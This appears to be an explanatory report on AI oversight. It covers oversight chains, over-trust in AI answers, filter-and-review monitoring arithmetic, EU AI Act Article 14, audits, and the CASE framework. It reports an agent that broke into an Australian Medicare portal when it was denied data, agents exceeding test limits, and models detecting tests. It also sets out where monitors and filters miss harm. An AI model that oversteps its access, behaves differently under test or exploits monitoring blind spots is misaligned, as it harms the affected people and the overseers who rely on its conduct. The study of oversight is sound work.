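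| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are better than one here, but with four, the additional chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the task favours neither side, adding a second step lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%. The calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently, but if the first overseer wrongly trusts a model, that model's verdicts may be worthless.

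The percentages for the four games are extrapolated from fitted lines, and the opponents were models instructed to play that role. These percentages are better evidence that oversight weakens as the gap widens than of how often it would fail in a real company today.

### Agreeing with the AI

People may also trust an AI reviewer, or the system under review, too readily. Recchia and colleagues tested this with difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%.

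In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Half of them also saw the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, but those participants did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

People in the second study had more time and better sources. Each of the 106 participants answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Those who saw the AI's answer scored 74%, and those who also received its suggestions for checking that answer scored 73%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

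Ten other people did the same research without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that working without AI is better, but some people evidently needed only the research to do much better than the AI.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers write down their own view before they see the AI's. Recchia's participants first estimated how likely each answer was, but still moved towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had little reason to defend their first guess. Recording a view first may work better for reviewers who know the subject.

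Both studies used OpenAI models from 2023. Today's models are right more often, so accepting their answers works better on average, but reviewers also get less practice at finding mistakes.

Another approach is to let AI advisers settle their differences before a weaker judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried this on 620 expert-level questions where two advisers had given different answers and one of them was right. In a debate each adviser had to defend its original answer. In the new method, both looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could change its mind. The judges were less capable AI models. Their average accuracy was:

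| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judges and question sets. But the judge contributed very little. Jiang and colleagues report that one judge accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it almost always accepted the answer when both advisers were wrong. Following the stronger adviser would have been slightly more accurate, if someone had known which one it was. The method also assumes that the advisers honestly try to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that both their method and debate are vulnerable to a dishonest adviser.

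Some work is hard to judge even when everyone is honest. Chen and colleagues' research agents could measure their progress with tests, but nobody can test a research proposal before the research is done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

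Even the researchers had help in reaching 77%, because they discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The score also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. For now, an AI that filters dangerous commands is a much more reliable way to extend its users' capacity to review than one that evaluates research.

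Test results are also less informative when models detect that they may be in a test, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

### What 200 careful reviews can cover

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and its overseers have time for 200 careful reviews. Assume for now that the overseers recognise every harmful action they review.

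If the overseers choose 200 actions at random, they see 2% of the total and find 0.4 harmful actions a day on average. They could instead have a filter read all 10,000 actions and pass on only the suspicious ones, which is attenuation in Beer's sense. Anthropic's earlier post gives error rates for two such filters. A quick first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first has flagged, reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. With those rates, the overseers would get these results on an average day:

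| Method | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | None | None | 200 | 0.4 |
| First stage only | 848 | 18.7 | 200 of 867 | 4.3 |
| Both stages | 40 | 16.6 | All 57 | 16.6 |

The first stage alone flags more of the harmful actions, but the overseers find only about a quarter as many because false alarms take up most of their reviews. If the system holds every flagged action until someone reviews it, the first stage alone stops more harm but leaves 667 actions waiting at the end of the day, nearly all of them harmless.

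The filter's advantage depends on careful review. If the overseers recognised only 13.6% of the harmful actions they saw, as Anthropic's testers did, then with both stages they would find 2.3 a day instead of 16.6. They might do better than the testers, however, because nearly three in ten of the flagged actions are harmful, compared with two in a thousand of all actions.

With both stages, the overseers have 143 reviews left each day. They can use these to check a random sample of the 9,943 actions that the filter let through, of which about 3.4 are harmful. They would find a harmful action roughly every 20 days. That prevents very little harm, but it can reveal a kind of harm that the filter never flags.

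In the worst case, all 20 harmful actions are of this kind, and the filter flags only the 40 harmless actions. Overseers who review only flagged actions then find none of the harmful ones, however careful they are. If they use their other 160 reviews for random checks, they find about two harmful actions a week.

A random sample also lets overseers estimate the most harm they could be missing. If reviewers check 200 random actions and find no harm, the overseers can be 95% confident that no more than about 150 of the day's 10,000 actions were harmful. After 30 such days, the limit falls to about five a day, provided the reviewers would have recognised any harm they saw.

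## What laws and audits can regulate in AI, 2024 to 2026

Governments, auditors and AI companies are all regulators in Ashby's sense, so how well each can regulate depends on what it can observe, how soon, and how it can respond. Overseers inside a company can look up any action its agents have recorded, but a government usually cannot, and may learn of an agent's misconduct only if the company reports it.

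### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sets its main requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, and Article 14 requires providers to design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
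- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two items give the overseer responses, and the others give the knowledge to choose between them. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

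Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, because the classification depends on use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but lists no such trigger for one that writes and deploys code. So Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, generally does not apply to programmers approving a coding agent's commands.

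As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is that the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were not ready. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) gives the original August 2026 date.

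Systems already on the market by those dates must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a private company buys a hiring system in November 2027 and nobody redesigns it, Article 14 may never apply to it.

### Blame without the power to prevent

Critics of human oversight argue that the overseer may take the blame for failures that nobody in that position could prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to absorb the force of a crash.

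Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many decisions one overseer may have to review. If an agent ranks 1,000 job applicants a day and one person has eight hours to review its decisions, that person has about 29 seconds for each applicant, even before approval fatigue sets in. If the agent unfairly rejects someone, the company's records will still show that a person approved the decision.

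Its wording answers part of the objection, because it requires the provider to make effective oversight possible and does not require the overseer to catch every error. An investigator should therefore ask whether the overseer had the time, information and authority to intervene, which an ordinary log of the agent's actions may not record.

### What an audit or a log can show

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines what a log must contain to support a legal finding. Records of actions, times and permissions alone cannot show whether a person could have stopped an action. The log must also record who had the authority to stop it and how long they had.

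In another of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential papers about a company takeover, and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. The possible offence is that information from the papers reached the traders. A list of these actions cannot show whether that happened, so the log also has to label the papers as confidential and record which sources each message drew on. Recording ten times as many actions without these details would not help. Including them does not guarantee that the log is accurate or complete. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to reach findings from different kinds of log, but has not yet reported results.

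Janssen also uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-time audit cannot be the only check on agents that choose their own course of action, because they keep producing new behaviour after it. Janssen adds that this is a qualitative use of the law and not a proof. The conclusion depends on whether the system's behaviour changes after the audit in ways that need a different response. A single inspection may be enough for a thermostat that follows the same rule for years.

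There is some evidence that an AI system can do well in one setting and badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An audit in Anthropic's offices would probably have given too favourable a picture of how the system would perform at the newspaper.

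An audit can quickly go out of date. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance each month of becoming unsafe because of an update or a new tool, it has about a 54% chance of still being safe a year after passing its audit. An annual audit that always detected the problem would still leave it in place for about six months on average. A monthly audit would reduce that to about two weeks.

Continuous monitoring can raise false alarms, and it cannot replace an auditor who reads training records or interviews staff. The AI Act requires both an assessment of high-risk systems before sale and automatic logs and monitoring afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that public authorities still check too intermittently to intervene in what agents do. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

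### The CASE framework

Telukunta and colleagues propose a more elaborate scheme, CASE, for companies that run many agents. It assigns a discipline to each scale: control theory to the single agent, the study of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to the people who supervise them, and engineering operations to the whole fleet. The name comes from the initials. Beer's viable system model repeats the same functions at every level, and CASE draws on it for the idea that each team should run a full oversight loop for its own agents. CASE also adopts Beer's alarm, but sends it straight to an accountable executive.

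Its most useful warning is that a company that gets better at deploying agents may end up with more of them than its oversight can handle. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950. The number of pairs that actually interact may be much smaller, because many agents share no data or tools, but someone has to find out which ones do.

The framework also gives a condition for adequate oversight:

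V_human × G ≥ V_agents

Here G is the amplification that people get from filters, summaries and AI assistants. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to calculate both sides of the condition and not to deploy agents if it fails. But the result depends on whether variety is measured as a number of possibilities or in bits. Suppose a supervisor has four possible responses, and ten independent agents can each be in one of four states. The agents then have about a million combined states, so G must be at least about 262,000. In bits, the supervisor has 2 and the agents have 20, so a G of 10 is enough.

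Another of their formulas requires H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where O is the oversight and A is the agents' behaviour. This condition always holds, because the right-hand side is the mutual information between O and A, which can never exceed H(O). Even an overseer who does nothing satisfies it, since both sides are then zero.

So far the only evidence for the framework comes from public records and its designers' experience of running agents. Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 incidents, 22 software tools and 35 companies' deployments. They found that 82% of the incidents involved more than one of the four layers, that no tool fully covered interactions between agents, and that all 35 deployments fell into the lowest of five maturity levels. However, they counted any capability a company had not publicly described as missing, so the low scores partly measure what companies publish.

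Two of Telukunta and colleagues' predictions failed. They expected a substantial share of incidents to belong mainly to the group or supervision layers, but only 15% did. They also expected supervision to be the weakest layer in most deployments, but the layer for groups of agents was. Reporting these failures makes the work more credible, but it does not show that the framework prevents incidents. Showing that would require a trial in independent organisations, which they invite others to run.

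### How news of the Medicare breach travelled

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending in Australia. When the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

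Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government tabled in parliament. In Australian time, the news took this long to reach the top of the government:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
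| Services Australia reads the email | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office and national security officials learn of it | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

The total is 92 days. (Many reports put the time between the breach and the email at 84 days, because they count from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.)

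Each stage of the delay needs its own remedy. OpenAI had sent the email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Checking it hourly would have saved about a day and a half. A law requiring companies to report a breach within three days of discovering it would have saved 26 days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found the breach by looking back through billions of test and training runs. To find it sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor those runs as they happened, or Services Australia would have had to notice the intrusion. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

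The agent's visit was over long before anyone could have responded, but the weakness it had found was still there. Suppose the weakness stayed open until Services Australia confirmed it, 88 days after the breach, and each day there was a 1% chance that a criminal would also find it. The chance of a second break-in would then have been 59%. The three-day reporting law would have reduced it to 46%. If the agency had detected the intrusion on the day it happened and fixed the weakness within five days, the chance would have been 5%.

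OpenAI's most specific public account of the 29 days, reported in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, was that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

No law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

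A tester who is already watching can report problems much faster. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute told it on 3 August about agents that had exceeded the limits of a test begun on 25 July, a delay of at most nine days. The institute was running the test, so it had the records and a reason to read them.

In November Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026), but Albanese has said that reporting will become compulsory. He also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. Penalties would give the government another way to respond to incidents, and evaluations and compulsory reports would give it more information to act on.

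### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work within an AI company can learn of problems before the company reports them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

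In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can observe far more than a government that depends on companies' reports, but they have less power to intervene. METR can publish its findings but must rely on others to act on them, whereas a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change.

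Six people also cannot read every run. If each read 100 a day, they would need more than 4,500 years to read a billion. They could do more by testing whether the company's own monitoring works, for instance by planting known misconduct in the records. In the Medicare case, they might have helped most during the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not, if their access covered security incidents and their agreement let them speak.

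### What access before release leaves out

A government might instead require every model to be tested before release. Testing can reveal dangerous abilities while the company can still fix them or hold the model back. But it would not have prevented the Medicare breach, which happened during a company's internal test. It also cannot cover the tools that customers later connect to a model, the instructions they give it, or the other agents it interacts with.

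Doubling the testing period from 30 days to 60 would make the tests more thorough but would not close any of these gaps. Tinbergen's rule describes the same difficulty, in which a government with only one policy instrument cannot meet a second target by using that instrument more strongly. Internal use needs monitoring inside the company, and changes after release need reports and inspections.

The European Union's July regulation gives the EU's AI Office some of these further instruments. For the systems it supervises, the office can demand access and explanations, order a company to keep documents, inspect its premises and impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can add a penalty for each day of delay. All of these powers still depend on the office knowing what to investigate.

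### Detailed rules or broad duties

Lawmakers also have to decide how detailed to make the rules for companies. A detailed rule makes it clear what a company must do and easy for an inspector to check, but lawmakers have to foresee the situations it needs to cover. A general duty to prevent unauthorised access would have covered the Medicare breach, while a rule against agents logging in with stolen passwords would have missed it, because the agent got in without any password.

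A broad duty can cover situations that nobody has listed, but Ashby's law still applies. If a legislature does not write a rule for every combination of circumstances, companies, inspectors and courts must choose the right response. They know more about the particular case, but they need the skill and time to judge it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that governments struggle to pay for this expertise, and that companies may weaken the requirements when they help to write the standards used to interpret them.

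Vague wording also makes it easier for a company to delay. OpenAI could argue that 29 days was prompt notification, given the facts it had to check, but not that 29 days would meet a three-day deadline. Detailed rules therefore suit deadlines, the contents of logs and inspectors' access, which lawmakers can specify without predicting what an agent will do. A broad duty is better suited to preventing harm. Article 14 uses both approaches. It requires effective oversight without defining it for every system, but specifies that two people must confirm a biometric match.
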